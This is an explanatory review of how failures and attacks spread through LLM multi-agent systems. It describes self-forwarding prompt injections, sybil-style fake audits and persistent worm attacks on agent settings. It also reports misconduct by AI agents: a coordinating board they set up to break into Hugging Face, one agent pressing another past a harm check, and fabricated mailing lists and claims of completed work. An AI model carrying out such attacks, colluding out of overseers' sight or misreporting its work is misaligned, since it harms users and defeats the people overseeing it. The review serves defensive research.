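Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so the trade-off is not absolute. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes a study by Hussain and Nielbo that helps explain when a model can avoid it. Across 23 models, most fixes that made a model resist wrong peers also made it ignore right ones. Letting the models reason before answering made them better at both resisting wrong peers and accepting right ones on questions whose answer they could work out, but the trade-off remained on two harder sets of questions. The supplier's account number is like those harder questions, because an agent can't work it out by reasoning.

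Anthropic tested only its own models. Its hidden-profile scores also don't show whether a group failed because an informed member kept quiet or because the others ignored what it said.

### Less checking in teams

An agent in a team may also skip a check that it would have made working alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight coders, using five Claude models. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs under $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the task tested which goal the agents would sacrifice.

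Programs written by teams caught a smaller share of the sepsis cases than programs written by single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, about 35 with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and five or fewer with the other two models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to trade readership against misinformation, teams fell short by 3 points with Mythos Preview and by 12 to 17 with the other models. A model's record on one task is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave on another.

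The researchers had a model read the agents' transcripts to find out what had gone wrong. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice that it would harm patients, or try to fix the harm when they did notice. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but the link was weaker on the recommender, where it held consistently for only one model. Each coder tended to stay within its own part of the program. This is a reasonable way to follow instructions, but it leaves no agent looking after the whole, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

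Reviews by fellow coders, dedicated reviewers or the manager did not close the gap between teams and single agents, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but not others. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out what a safe system had to do, and to make one coder the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any part of it. This brought teams back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task, but closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6 on the recommender. The safety lead seems to have worked by restoring the missing checks. The document had little effect on checking and probably made the agents' choices more cautious.

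Responsibility without that authority may not be enough. Ying and colleagues warned coordinators that they would be held responsible for what their workers did. After the warning, DeepSeek's coordinator passed on 3 harmful requests instead of 32, but GPT-5's worker fully carried out 26 tasks instead of 18. The researchers suspect that GPT-5's coordinator made its requests look more acceptable, so the worker found them harder to refuse.

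At the firm, the equivalent of a safety lead would be one agent assigned to confirm every change of bank details, with access to the original letters and the power to stop a payment. However, Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments included no compromised agents, and an attacker who took over the safety lead would gain all of its authority.

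## How one compromised agent affects the others

An attacker who controls one of the firm's 31 agents can affect the other 30 without breaking into them, by using what they already accept from that agent, such as its requests, its reports, its reputation and the files it writes. How the failure spreads and what evidence it leaves depend on which of these the attacker uses.

| What travels | An example at the firm | What a log of messages records |
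|---|---|---|
| Instructions that agents forward | A message tells each agent to send out private data and pass the message on | The same request, many times over |
| False claims | The purchasing worker reports a wrong account number | Ordinary work |
| Borrowed reputation | The payments lead repeats an accusation, and others believe it because of who posted it | The payments lead as the accuser |
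| Private data passed through intermediaries | A customer-service worker asks for an employee's address because another agent told it to | A colleague's question and an answer |
| Altered files or memory | A worker changes the supplier list in the shared folder | Nothing |

Forwarded instructions stand out most because the message must include an instruction for each agent to pass it on. A false supplier account number can spread without one because agents routinely relay supplier details as part of their work.

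### A test on a live platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks by all of these routes on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to versions of GPT-5, and each acted for a person. A timer activated them every few minutes to post in a forum, send private messages, transfer currency or trade. By the time of the test, they had weeks of past conversations and established reputations. As safeguards, the platform made agents wait 30 minutes between posts, limited how often they could use their tools, and removed access to some tools if other agents voted them down.

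In the first attack, the researchers sent one agent a message that asked for private data from its principal's wallet and told it to pass the message on. All six agents in the test group disclosed the data and forwarded the message. Each agent chose the next recipient itself, so the attacker did not need to plan a route. After six handoffs the message came back to the first agent, and it kept circulating for more than twelve minutes until the agents reached their action limits. By then the agents had made over 100 model calls, which their principals paid for.

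All six agents complied, but the group was too small for this to be conclusive. If only 61% of the platform's agents would have complied, all six would still have done so about one time in twenty.

The second attack exploited agents' reputations. The researchers manipulated one agent into posting a false claim that another agent was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few more to vote for the post and comment on it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that had posted it. Other agents invented supporting evidence, and one agent that objected received more downvotes than upvotes. The person whose agent made the accusation had neither written nor approved it, and nothing in the forum pointed to the attacker.

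This was a single campaign, and agents that the researchers had nudged wrote some of the early comments. It is also hard to say how unusual 299 comments were without a figure for ordinary posts. The invented evidence is more informative than the count because it gave later readers what looked like independent reports.

In the third attack, agents that tried to check a claim ended up asking the attacker. The researchers registered three agents with official-sounding names through the normal sign-up. All three contacted each target about the same invented audit, and each named the other two as able to confirm it. Many targets complied. One listed five agents it had exchanged private messages with and summarised the conversations. Another added text from the attacker to its own standing instructions, so one conversation could affect its later work. A third target reported that it had already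 completed the verification, though the system's logs contained no sign of it.

Some agents refused, and one wrote that "a chorus is not a credential". Microsoft Research does not report what share of the targeted agents complied. To protect themselves, the targets needed to know that one person controlled all three agents. Proof of who sent each message would not have shown this, because the three agents wrote under their own names.

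The fourth attack went through an intermediary. A person had entrusted an agent with sensitive details, including a disability accommodation, a medical schedule and an emergency contact. The attacker asked a second agent to find out about the first and report back, and never contacted the first agent. The second agent wrote its own longer, friendlier request instead of forwarding the attacker's. The first agent disclosed the details over five messages, and the second agent relayed them to the attacker.

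After the first handoff, no message mentioned the attacker. An overseer could find copies of the relay message from the first attack by searching for its wording, but that search would miss this case because the two requests shared no wording. The overseer would have to compare the two conversations and work out that one had caused the other. The result rests mainly on one exchange, although the researchers saw related behaviour elsewhere. Some agents passed false security alerts to their own principals, so the attacker reached people as well as agents.

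A few agents became more cautious without anyone telling them to. One, told only in general terms to protect its principal's private data, began posting warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a statement about privacy that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later repeated the statement's wording when they refused attacks that had worked before.

The caution spread the same way as the attacks, through agents adopting what a peer had written. That is encouraging, but Microsoft Research does not report how much less often the attacks succeeded, or compare these agents with a group that had never seen the post. Agents that readily act on warnings can also do harm. The false accusation also looked like a security warning, and 42 agents joined in.

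### Spread through shared files and memory

Most of these attacks involved a message, but a failure can also spread without one. Suppose the purchasing worker saves the false account number in a supplier list in the shared folder, and a payments worker opens the list three weeks later. The purchasing worker may have stopped running by then, and an overseer who reads every message between agents would not see the number pass between them.

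The AI Village produced a well-documented case in 2025, without any attacker. Four agents, running on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, were organising a public event around a story they had written. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, by the group that runs the Village, tells what happened:

1. OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up.
2. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and saved an empty one under the list's name.
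3. All four agents spent four days trying to recover the missing contacts, although people told them repeatedly that the list had never existed.
4. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the help desk.

The empty file made the claim harder to correct, because an agent that looked for the list would find a file with the right name. The agents' notes had a similar effect. According to AI Digest, o3 made things up more often than the other agents, which tended to accept what it said and write it into their memories. Each agent then had its own record contradicting the people who corrected it.

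The agents also believed that they had lost responses to their sign-up form. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline of the project, quotes an organiser who told them that one agent had probably made up the responses and that all the agents had then recorded them.

Such records become more convincing with time. Kozobarich explains in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that an agent in the Village takes 40 actions and then decides what to add to its memory file, which it shortens when it gets too long. After several rounds of shortening, a conclusion may survive without its original doubts.

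In one reported case, agents that had built a tool for checking eligibility for benefits offered it to the charity Heifer International, which sent a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that the tool was useful, and by the end of the campaign they were telling others that Heifer's staff used it to check more than 100 million people. In another case, people told agents that a document they had spent a day looking for did not exist, and the agents decided that the people were trying to deceive them. The agents treated their logs, which showed only that they had searched for the document, as proof that it existed.

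These are anecdotes from a public experiment without controls, and the agents in the mailing-list case ran on models from early 2025. Stronger models would probably make up such things less often, but they can also do much more with a shared place, as an incident at OpenAI in 2026 showed.

### An unplanned message board at OpenAI

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) describes what happened when the company tested the hacking abilities of several models. OpenAI meant most of the agents in these tests to work alone and gave them no way to message one another. But the agents could all reach one internal service that supplied software packages, and they found they could leave notes there. The first note dates from 12 May, when an agent in a training run asked whether any other agent had a file it needed. Over the following weeks the notes grew into a message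 board.

In July, agents used a board of this kind to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also gained access to parts of OpenAI's own research systems. They were trying to get passing scores on tests, many of which they could not solve. No outside attacker directed them, and no one had asked them to do this.

OpenAI let outside investigators examine the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the board between 8 and 13 July. A chart of permitted links would have shown no connections between these agents. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. At one a minute, the firm's reviewer would need 146 eight-hour days to read all the messages and files.

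One agent became a coordinator, although nobody had appointed it. During its active periods, it handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from it, directly or through other agents.

OpenAI found that agents adopted goals from one another and did not consistently distrust them. One agent paused after reasoning that its next action was outside its task and might cause real harm. A second agent, which had no authority to approve the action, then told it to proceed and gave it a six-minute deadline. OpenAI believes the habit of communicating through side channels came from training in which agents learned to work in teams.

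It is less clear how contagious the behaviour was. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack soon joined in, but OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, most of which never used the board. As Anderson points out, an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have needed little persuasion. The company's figures fit this explanation. Of the 898 test tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent making steady progress on an ordinary job might have ignored the board.

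According to Anderson, OpenAI deliberately disabled monitoring systems during these evaluations. In its technical report, OpenAI makes a narrower claim, that it had turned off certain safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and that the automatic review used with its products was absent. It also says that the protections on its products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. The incident is therefore poor evidence of what agents could do under full monitoring.

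The security monitoring that remained raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff who investigated found that agents in an evaluation were using the package service as a message board. The on-call team advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July, after agents had compromised the service, OpenAI took it offline and rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board. The managers in charge of the response did not know about the board or understand its importance. By 8 July agents had made a new board. OpenAI did not connect the activity to Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the intrusion there had ended.

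The incident was not unique to OpenAI's models. Anderson reports that the UK's AI Security Institute saw copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 from separate test runs coordinate through public code repositories.

### Failures that survive a restart

Restarting a compromised agent may not fix it, because a restart clears the agent's context but not the files from which it loads its instructions and memories. An attack that gets into those files can take effect again after every restart.

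Researchers have studied attacks that copy themselves between agents since 2024. In *Agent Smith* (2024), Gu and colleagues simulated up to a million agents chatting in random pairs and found that one doctored image in a single agent's memory could spread to almost all of them. In *Prompt Infection* (2024), Lee and Tiwari showed the same kind of spread with text passed among cooperating agents. Both studies used systems built for research.

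In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked isolated copies of OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents that has more than 40,000 active installations. They counted an attack as successful only if it entered the target's settings, ran when the agent restarted, and was sent to other agents in later conversation. Across 2,250 trials with five models, 63% of attacks succeeded. The rate ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5.

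In 90 further trials, the researchers restarted the affected agent five times, and the attack was still in its settings at the end of every trial. OpenClaw loads those settings as the agent's own instructions, so the agent had little reason to question them.

The researchers also measured how far the attack travelled by following 90 chains for up to five hops, where a hop is a spread from one agent to the next. The average chain was 3.0 hops long when the attack spread by direct message, 4.1 when agents shared a web page, and 4.8 when they recommended an add-on package. Pages and packages deliver an exact copy each time, but agents reword the messages they send, and each rewording made the instructions vaguer and less authoritative. This made the attack more likely to die out, although rewording had also hidden the attacker in Microsoft's test.

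In these chains, 74% of attempts at each hop succeeded by direct message and 96% by add-on package. If the same rates applied at the 31-agent firm, a failure would survive the four handoffs from the purchasing worker to the payments worker 30% of the time by direct message and 85% of the time by add-on package.

Several features of the tests suggest that rates would be lower in practice. Unless they stated otherwise, Zhang and colleagues used MiniMax-M2.5, the most compliant of their models, so the results on persistence and chains probably describe an unfavourable case. The attacking agent could also try three times, in conversations of up to eight turns, and success on the first attempt ranged from 22% to 62%. The test agents had no ordinary traffic to distract them and no people watching, and none ran on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The paper's projection to 40,000 agents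 adds assumptions about how many others each agent meets.

### Agents that pass on a failure without showing harm

An agent can spread an attack while appearing healthy. With Kimi-K2.5, the attack entered the agent's settings in 65% of trials and the agent passed it on in 55%, but the harmful command ran in only 48%. So in at least 7% of trials, the agent spread the attack without running the harmful command. Zhang and colleagues call such agents "asymptomatic carriers". They arise because running a suspicious command and sending a message are separate decisions, and a model may be careful about one but not the other.

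A safeguard can also create carriers. When the researchers blocked the commands that the attack relied on, the harm stopped in all four models they tested. But the attack still entered the settings in 75% of trials, down from 79%, and agents still passed it on in 70%, down from 76%. Counting only harmful commands would miss this spread. The attack could still do damage if one of the agents later received wider permissions.

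A much more effective OpenClaw control confines the agent's tools to a sealed workspace, so that changes never reach the real settings. The attack failed in every trial with this control switched on, but none of the 82 readable configuration files that the researchers found in public had it enabled. Those files may not represent all OpenClaw users, since most people do not publish their settings.

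At the firm, three agents relay the false account number and only the payments worker sends money. A monitor that watches for unusual payments would flag the payments worker, which followed its instructions correctly. The purchasing lead, the coordinator and the payments lead would not trigger it. They might still have the false number in their memories and could send it out again with the next invoice, so repairing only the payments worker would leave the failure in place.

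An agent can be a carrier of this sort without a faulty safeguard or a divided model. Most agents in a large team spend their time passing on work, and few have the permissions that would let a false claim cause a loss.

### Whether a simple warning is enough

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such attacks may be easy to stop. It examines ideas and goals that lead an agent to pass them on. In *Agent Smith* and similar work, memory software did the copying, but here agents spread the ideas and goals only if another agent persuaded them to. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two took part in its fellowship programme.

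In one experiment, six agents shared a software project, and one of them had instructions to spread a belief. Harmless beliefs, such as a devotion to whales, spread more easily than harmful ones, such as the idea that AI should dominate people. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents adopted the devotion to whales but not the belief in AI dominance, whereas Gemini 3 Flash agents adopted both. Even when agents adopted a belief, they rarely took serious action. In one of 20 trials, they probed the network around them, but more often they tried to make the belief survive a restart.

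The second experiment tested longer chains. Agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost their context, so an idea could survive only in files. The researchers had a model search for the most contagious wording, and some of the messages it found spread steadily over many hops, including ones that made agents delete files. Agents that saved the text in their standing instructions passed it on 55% of the time, compared with 17% for agents that saved it elsewhere. This agrees with the AgentWorm results, in which the attack lasted because it had become part of the agent's instructions.

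In some chains, the original belief faded but the urge to pass something on remained. For example, an argument for AI rights became a general custom of treating each new agent with respect. An overseer who found only a late version might see nothing wrong with it and struggle to trace it to its source.

Models differed in susceptibility, and ability alone did not explain the differences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was completely immune and warned other agents instead of passing the text on. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with a task were harder to affect than idle ones, mostly because they focused on the task and forgot to pass the idea on.

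No agent took up the text when its instructions included one paragraph warning it about ideas that try to spread themselves, even after the researchers searched for new wording to get past the warning. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the affected one to delete the text. Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked for ideas spreading this way on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts but no clear success. They conclude that the risk is real but limited for now.

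Warnings did much less in the AgentWorm tests. Zhang and colleagues tried three, and the strongest, an instruction that agents never change their own settings at the request of a message, web page or add-on, lowered the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. The 37% figure comes from only 60 trials, but its margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so chance does not explain why it is above zero.

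The attack's route may explain part of the difference. Add-on packages, which *Mind Viruses* did not test, still succeeded half the time against the strongest warning. But direct messages also succeeded in 35% of trials, so the route cannot explain all of it. The two studies also used largely different models, and the AgentWorm attacker could try again after a refusal. Zhang and colleagues found another cause in the agents' records. Once the attack was in the settings, the model read it alongside the warning, gave both the same authority, and tended to follow whichever gave more specific instructions. Neither study tried the other's warning, so better wording might have closed much of the gap.

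Even a perfect warning of this kind would cover only part of the problem. It works because a request to copy a message is recognisable. The false account number comes with no unusual request, and neither did the empty file in the AI Village or the friendly questions from Microsoft's intermediary, so an agent could refuse every self-spreading message and still pass all three on.

*Mind Viruses* therefore gives good reason for optimism about forwarded instructions, but much less about false claims. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026), which studied false memories shared by groups of agents, proposes a different instruction for false claims, asking each agent to settle first on what it knows itself and then justify any move towards the group's version. This could help with a historical date or a fact of geography, but not with the supplier's account number, which the payments worker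 cannot know for itself.

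## A mathematical model of when a failure spreads

Warnings and attacks change how readily one agent accepts something from another. Whether a failure spreads or dies out also depends on how many others each agent reaches and how soon affected agents drop what they accepted. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines these three factors in a model based on the mathematics of epidemics, which gives a short condition for when a small error starts to grow. The condition helps in comparing layouts, but it can entirely miss a failure like the misdirected payment.

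### From one agent's chances to a threshold

The model follows a single false claim through a series of rounds. The spread probability, β, is the chance that an agent holding the claim passes it to a given neighbour in one round. The recovery rate, δ, is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it in one round, because the agent corrects itself or someone repairs it. The chance that agent i holds the claim in round t is sᵢ(t).

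1. A neighbour j passes the claim to agent i with probability β × sⱼ(t), which is the chance that j holds the claim multiplied by the chance that it gets across. The attempt fails with probability 1 − β sⱼ(t).
2. If the neighbours' attempts are independent, the chance that they all fail is the product of these terms. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore fᵢ(t) = 1 − ∏ (1 − β sⱼ(t)). With β = 0.05, one affected neighbour gives an agent a 5% chance of adopting the claim, and three give it a 14% chance.
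3. An agent holds the claim in the next round if it already held it and did not drop it, or if it did not hold it and a neighbour succeeded: sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) fᵢ(t).
4. Just after a small start, every sᵢ is close to zero. Then 1 − sᵢ is almost 1, and two neighbours hardly ever succeed in the same round, so fᵢ is roughly β times the sum of the neighbours' chances. The update becomes sᵢ(t + 1) ≈ (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + β Σ sⱼ(t).

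Because the last formula is linear, repeating it makes the pattern of affected agents settle into a fixed shape. Each further round then multiplies the pattern by 1 − δ + βρ, where ρ is the spectral radius of the interaction graph, the largest eigenvalue of its table of links. The pattern grows if this multiplier exceeds 1, or equivalently if βρ exceeds δ.

The spectral radius, ρ, measures how fast the number of possible routes through a network grows as a message is handed on. *Epidemics models in Networks* (2025) explains that, in the long run, each extra handoff multiplies the number of routes by ρ, including routes that double back. An agent in a ring can pass a message to two neighbours, so each handoff doubles the count and ρ is 2. In a full mesh of 31 agents, each has 30 neighbours, so ρ is 30. In a star of the same size, the centre can pass a message to 30 agents, but each outer agent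 can pass it only to the centre. Two handoffs therefore multiply the count by 30, and ρ is √30, or about 5.5.

In the firm's tree, a message from a team lead can reach a team lead in two handoffs by ten routes. Five go up to the coordinator and down to any of the five leads, including the sender, and five go down to one of the sender's five workers and back. The spectral radius is therefore √10, or about 3.2.

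### Four layouts for the same 31 agents

Suppose β is 0.05, δ is 0.2, and every link works in both directions. An affected agent then stays affected for five rounds on average, and a failure grows only if ρ is above 4.

| Layout | Spectral radius ρ | Ratio βρ/δ | Early change per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 0.5 | Shrinks by 10% |
| The firm's tree | 3.2 | 0.79 | Shrinks by 4% |
| Star | 5.5 | 1.37 | Grows by 7% |
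| Full mesh | 30 | 7.5 | More than doubles |

At these rates, the threshold is a spectral radius (ρ) of 4. A star has a spectral radius of √(n − 1), so it crosses the threshold above 17 agents, and a full mesh crosses it above 5. A ring never does, since its spectral radius is 2 at any size. For a tree with three levels, ρ² equals the number of leads plus the number of workers under each lead. The firm, with its five leads, would therefore reach the threshold at 11 workers per lead, or 61 agents in total.

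The tree's margin is still narrow, and a β just above 0.063 would eliminate it. A folder shared by all 31 agents would also eliminate it if they trust the folder's contents as much as they trust a message, because the ratio for anything stored there is 7.5.

Even above the threshold, the share of agents holding the claim at any one time can be small. Once the full formula from step 3 settles, that share is about 10% in the star, compared with about 78% in the mesh.

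### What the threshold misses in a one-way chain

In a one-way chain, no route returns to an earlier agent, and no routes remain after 30 handoffs. The spectral radius ρ is therefore 0, so the condition rules out growth however large β is. *Trophic structure predicts seizure propagation in brain network models* (2026) proves more generally that ρ is 0 if a graph has no loops, 1 if it has loops but none overlap, and more than 1 if some loops overlap.

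An error can still travel the whole length of a chain, as AgentWorm often did in the five-hop tests. The threshold shows whether a failure can keep itself going, which requires loops. But the firm loses its money the first time the false account number reaches a payments worker, which takes four successful handoffs and doesn't require an outbreak.

*The connection between non-normality and trophic coherence in directed graphs* (2024) describes the same thing on a larger scale, with a spread that reaches most of a strongly one-way network and then disappears. Conversely, *Epidemic threshold in directed networks* (Li, Wang and Van Mieghem, 2013) treats the threshold in such networks as a lower bound, so a ratio slightly above 1 does not guarantee lasting spread. For workflows that run in one direction, *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) instead adds up an error's effects along the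 paths the work actually took.

### How well the model fits real agents

Xie and colleagues fitted the model to teams of five agents over five rounds, with 20 trials for each layout. They planted a random codeword in one agent and counted another agent as affected once its output contained the exact codeword.

| Layout | Fitted β | Fitted δ | Spectral radius | Agents affected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
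| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
| Chain with some reverse links | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0 to 1.7, depending on the links | 82% |
| Full mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 98% |

The one-way chain, which the researchers call "layered", confirms that the shortcut can miss a spread. The chain's βρ is 0, below even a δ of 0.005, yet the codeword reached 92% of agents. The full formula fits the chain closely because it follows each agent separately. But this fit is a weaker test than it looks. The researchers set every agent's starting value in the model to the share of agents affected after the first observed round, so the fit doesn't test the codeword's first steps away from its source.

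The third layout gave each of the chain's four links a 30% chance of also working in reverse. A single two-way link is enough to raise ρ from 0 to 1 and put the team far past the threshold, but the codeword ended up in fewer agents.

The recovery rates are all close to zero because an agent that has repeated a codeword rarely stops within five rounds. Almost any layout with a loop therefore meets the condition βρ > δ, so the condition can't separate risky layouts from safe ones. Xie and colleagues added a layer that filters messages, which cut the share of affected agents in a star layout from 80% to 18%, but βρ still stayed above δ. Over a few rounds, the speed of growth matters more than whether a team is above the threshold. The researchers call the condition a heuristic, not a calibrated prediction.

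The fitted β also varies from 0.37 to 0.92, although it is meant to describe the agents, not their layout. Perhaps an agent copies more of a message when it receives only one than when it receives four. A low β does not make the mesh safe, because even at 0.37, an agent with four affected neighbours has an 84% chance of being affected in a single round.

Copying a codeword takes no persuasion, so these rates may not carry over to false claims. In a separate test, the researchers planted a plausible but outdated notice in teams of three or four agents, each built with one of six common software packages. The notice reached every agent with five of the six packages. When the researchers fitted the model to records of real attacks, it was typically off by about 17 percentage points, compared with 3 to 7 for the codewords. CrewAI and LangGraph, two packages with the same star layout, had β values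 of 0.22 and 0.47, so the software matters as well as the layout.

### Starting at the hub

In the same model, the damage a failure does depends on where it starts. In the early rounds, an agent's weight is proportional to the number of long routes that begin with it. In the firm's tree, a failure that starts with the coordinator has five times the weight of one that starts with a worker.

Xie and colleagues tested this on CrewAI and LangGraph teams of four. The false notice affected 100% of the team in both when it started with the manager, but only 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph when it started with a worker.

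The manager's advantage is therefore about six- to tenfold, whereas the formula gives a four-agent star an initial advantage of only 1.7. The most likely explanation is that β differs by direction, because workers act on what a manager tells them but a manager can ignore a worker. This fits the earlier finding that lower-ranking agents comply more.

The model can accommodate this if each link has its own β, an extension that *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) describes. But the threshold still doesn't reflect the difference. Suppose the firm's agents adopt 25% of what comes from above and 1% of what comes from below. A loop needs one handoff in each direction, so only the product of the two rates matters, and that product is the same as if both rates were 5%. The ratio stays at 0.79, even though each lead is now five times as likely to adopt a false claim from the coordinator.

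### Reproduction numbers in larger systems

Epidemiologists usually state the threshold as a reproduction number, which is the average number of others that one affected individual affects before recovering, when nearly everyone else is still unaffected. A failure tends to grow if this number is above 1. When all agents have the same number of links, the reproduction number is approximately βρ/δ. In the 31-agent mesh, an affected agent has 30 neighbours, a 5% chance of affecting each one per round, and five rounds before it recovers, which gives 30 × 0.05 × 5 = 7.5.

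*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) estimated how many others each affected agent goes on to affect, using simulated workplaces and social circles of 30 people, each with a personal AI assistant. The assistants could affect one another only through documents that their users exchanged. In 12 runs with four models, the average was 1.3 to 2.1 for agents affected early. It fell below 1 as fewer unaffected agents remained, by which time the attack had reached 60% to 100% of all agents.

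Few of the agents were close to these averages. In the same runs, 53% of affected agents did not pass the failure on to any other agent, while the 20% that spread it most caused 69% of the spread. Each of the three largest spreaders was the agent whose documents had the most readers.

Zhang and colleagues projected their AgentWorm attack onto 40,000 installations of OpenClaw. They assumed that an affected agent meets five others in each cycle of interaction and that operators repair 5% of affected agents per cycle. An agent running on Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, would then affect two others per cycle, and one running on MiniMax-M2.5 would affect 4.2. In both cases the attack levels off with at least 95% of agents affected. If operators repair half of the affected agents every cycle, it levels off at 37% to 58%, depending on the model. It dies out only if operators repair agents at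 that higher rate and each agent meets just one other per cycle.

The projection's figures of 2 and 4.2 are labeled reproduction numbers, but they count new cases per cycle. At a 5% repair rate, an affected agent has about 20 cycles to spread the attack, so the usual reproduction number, which counts new cases over that whole period, would be much higher. More important, the outcome depends on the five contacts and the two repair rates, and no measurement supports any of these values. The success rates are probably too high for ordinary use, for the reasons given earlier, although they leave out asymptomatic carriers, which also spread the attack.

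Two other papers use the terms differently. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) treats the spectral radius and the reproduction number as separate quantities, and uses the reproduction number to estimate how many further unsupported claims each unsupported claim generates. *Contagion Networks* (2026) sets each agent's influence on itself to 1, so the spectral radius exceeds 1 whenever the agents influence one another at all. A value above 1 therefore doesn't have its usual meaning in that paper.

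### How often a failure starts

A reproduction number describes what happens after a failure begins. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) treat how often failures start as a separate quantity, because even rare starts add up. The firm's agents take 9,920 actions in an eight-hour day. If each action had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting something unsafe, the chance of at least one start that day would be 63%.

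Their experiment compared how often agents started unsafe work with how often they continued another agent's. On 20 ordinary tasks, agents in four model set-ups took a prohibited action in 0% to 5% of cases. When the same agents inherited another agent's unsafe work in progress, the rate was 40% to 95%. When they were asked directly for the same harmful result, the rate was 10% to 90%, and in every set-up it was lower than with the inherited work.

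If these were adoption rates, and each affected agent handed its work to three others, the reproduction number would be between 1.2 and 2.9. Wu and colleagues warn against this step. They used a modified model to write the unsafe work and measured only one handoff, so nobody knows how often the second agent would have affected a third. Zero harm in 20 tasks also does not prove safety, since the true rate could be as high as 14%.

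### Whether more links are always worse

If the threshold were the only concern, the firm should remove as many links as it can, but agents also use links to correct one another. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, work out when a system can have enough links to be accurate but few enough to be safe. In their example, each of 32 agents is right 65% of the time on its own, and each takes a majority vote of its own answer and its neighbours'. An agent needs 16 neighbours for that vote to be right 90% of the time.

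The upper limit depends on how readily agents adopt a false claim. With the amount of contact assumed for each link, agents that adopt a third of the false claims they receive can have up to 24 neighbours before errors start to grow, which leaves a safe range of 16 to 24. If they adopt two-thirds, errors grow even at 16, and no such network meets both requirements. The lower limit assumes independent errors, so agents that share a model would need more neighbours, or could never reach 90%.

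This analysis, like the table of four layouts, assumes that every added link brings the same amount of extra contact. Niu and colleagues show that if each agent instead has a fixed amount of communication to divide among its neighbours, the threshold no longer depends on the number of links. If each of the firm's agents had the same total contact as an agent in the ring, all four layouts would score 0.5. The assumption of extra contact per link fits a post that every agent reads, while the assumption of a fixed total fits messages written to one recipient at a time.

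The researchers also ran 21,000 simulations with 32 agents and found no sharp threshold. They counted an outbreak when an error reached at least seven agents. With fixed contact per link, this happened in 4.6% of runs at a reproduction number of 0.64, in 19.6% at 1.2, and in 58.4% at 2.4. In a system the size of the firm, a ratio of 0.79 therefore means a lower risk of an outbreak than 1.37, but does not rule one out.

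### Testing the assumptions

The formula treats contacts as independent, so each additional affected neighbour raises an agent's chance of adopting a claim by less than the one before. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) measured this chance directly and found an S-shaped curve, in which the first few peers had little effect and a few more were enough to make the agent adopt the claim. With such a curve, one affected agent in a mesh may persuade nobody, while several that start together may persuade everyone. A threshold calculated for a small start does not cover the second case.

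In their networks of 30 agents, false claims also spread further when an agent's neighbours were linked to one another, reaching an average of 67% of agents, compared with 43% in random networks with the same number of links. The experiments used two small, older models and claims about the next day's weather and traffic. In the conformity study of frontier models mentioned earlier, ten peers had no more influence than five, which does not fit the same curve.

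**A constant β.** Banerjee and Moghaddas found that a plausible claim needed 3 expert peers, or more than 9 unreliable ones, to reach a 50% chance of adoption. Niu and colleagues seem to report the opposite, a constant rate of one in three neighbours persuaded, but that rate came from the set-up of their test. Each of six copies of the model grok-4.3 saw a reliability score for its own source and another for the peer's report, and always followed the one with the higher score. The scores favoured the peer for two of the six agents. On average, an agent with a false claim therefore persuaded a third of its neighbours: 0.67 of two, 1.33 of four and 1.67 of five.

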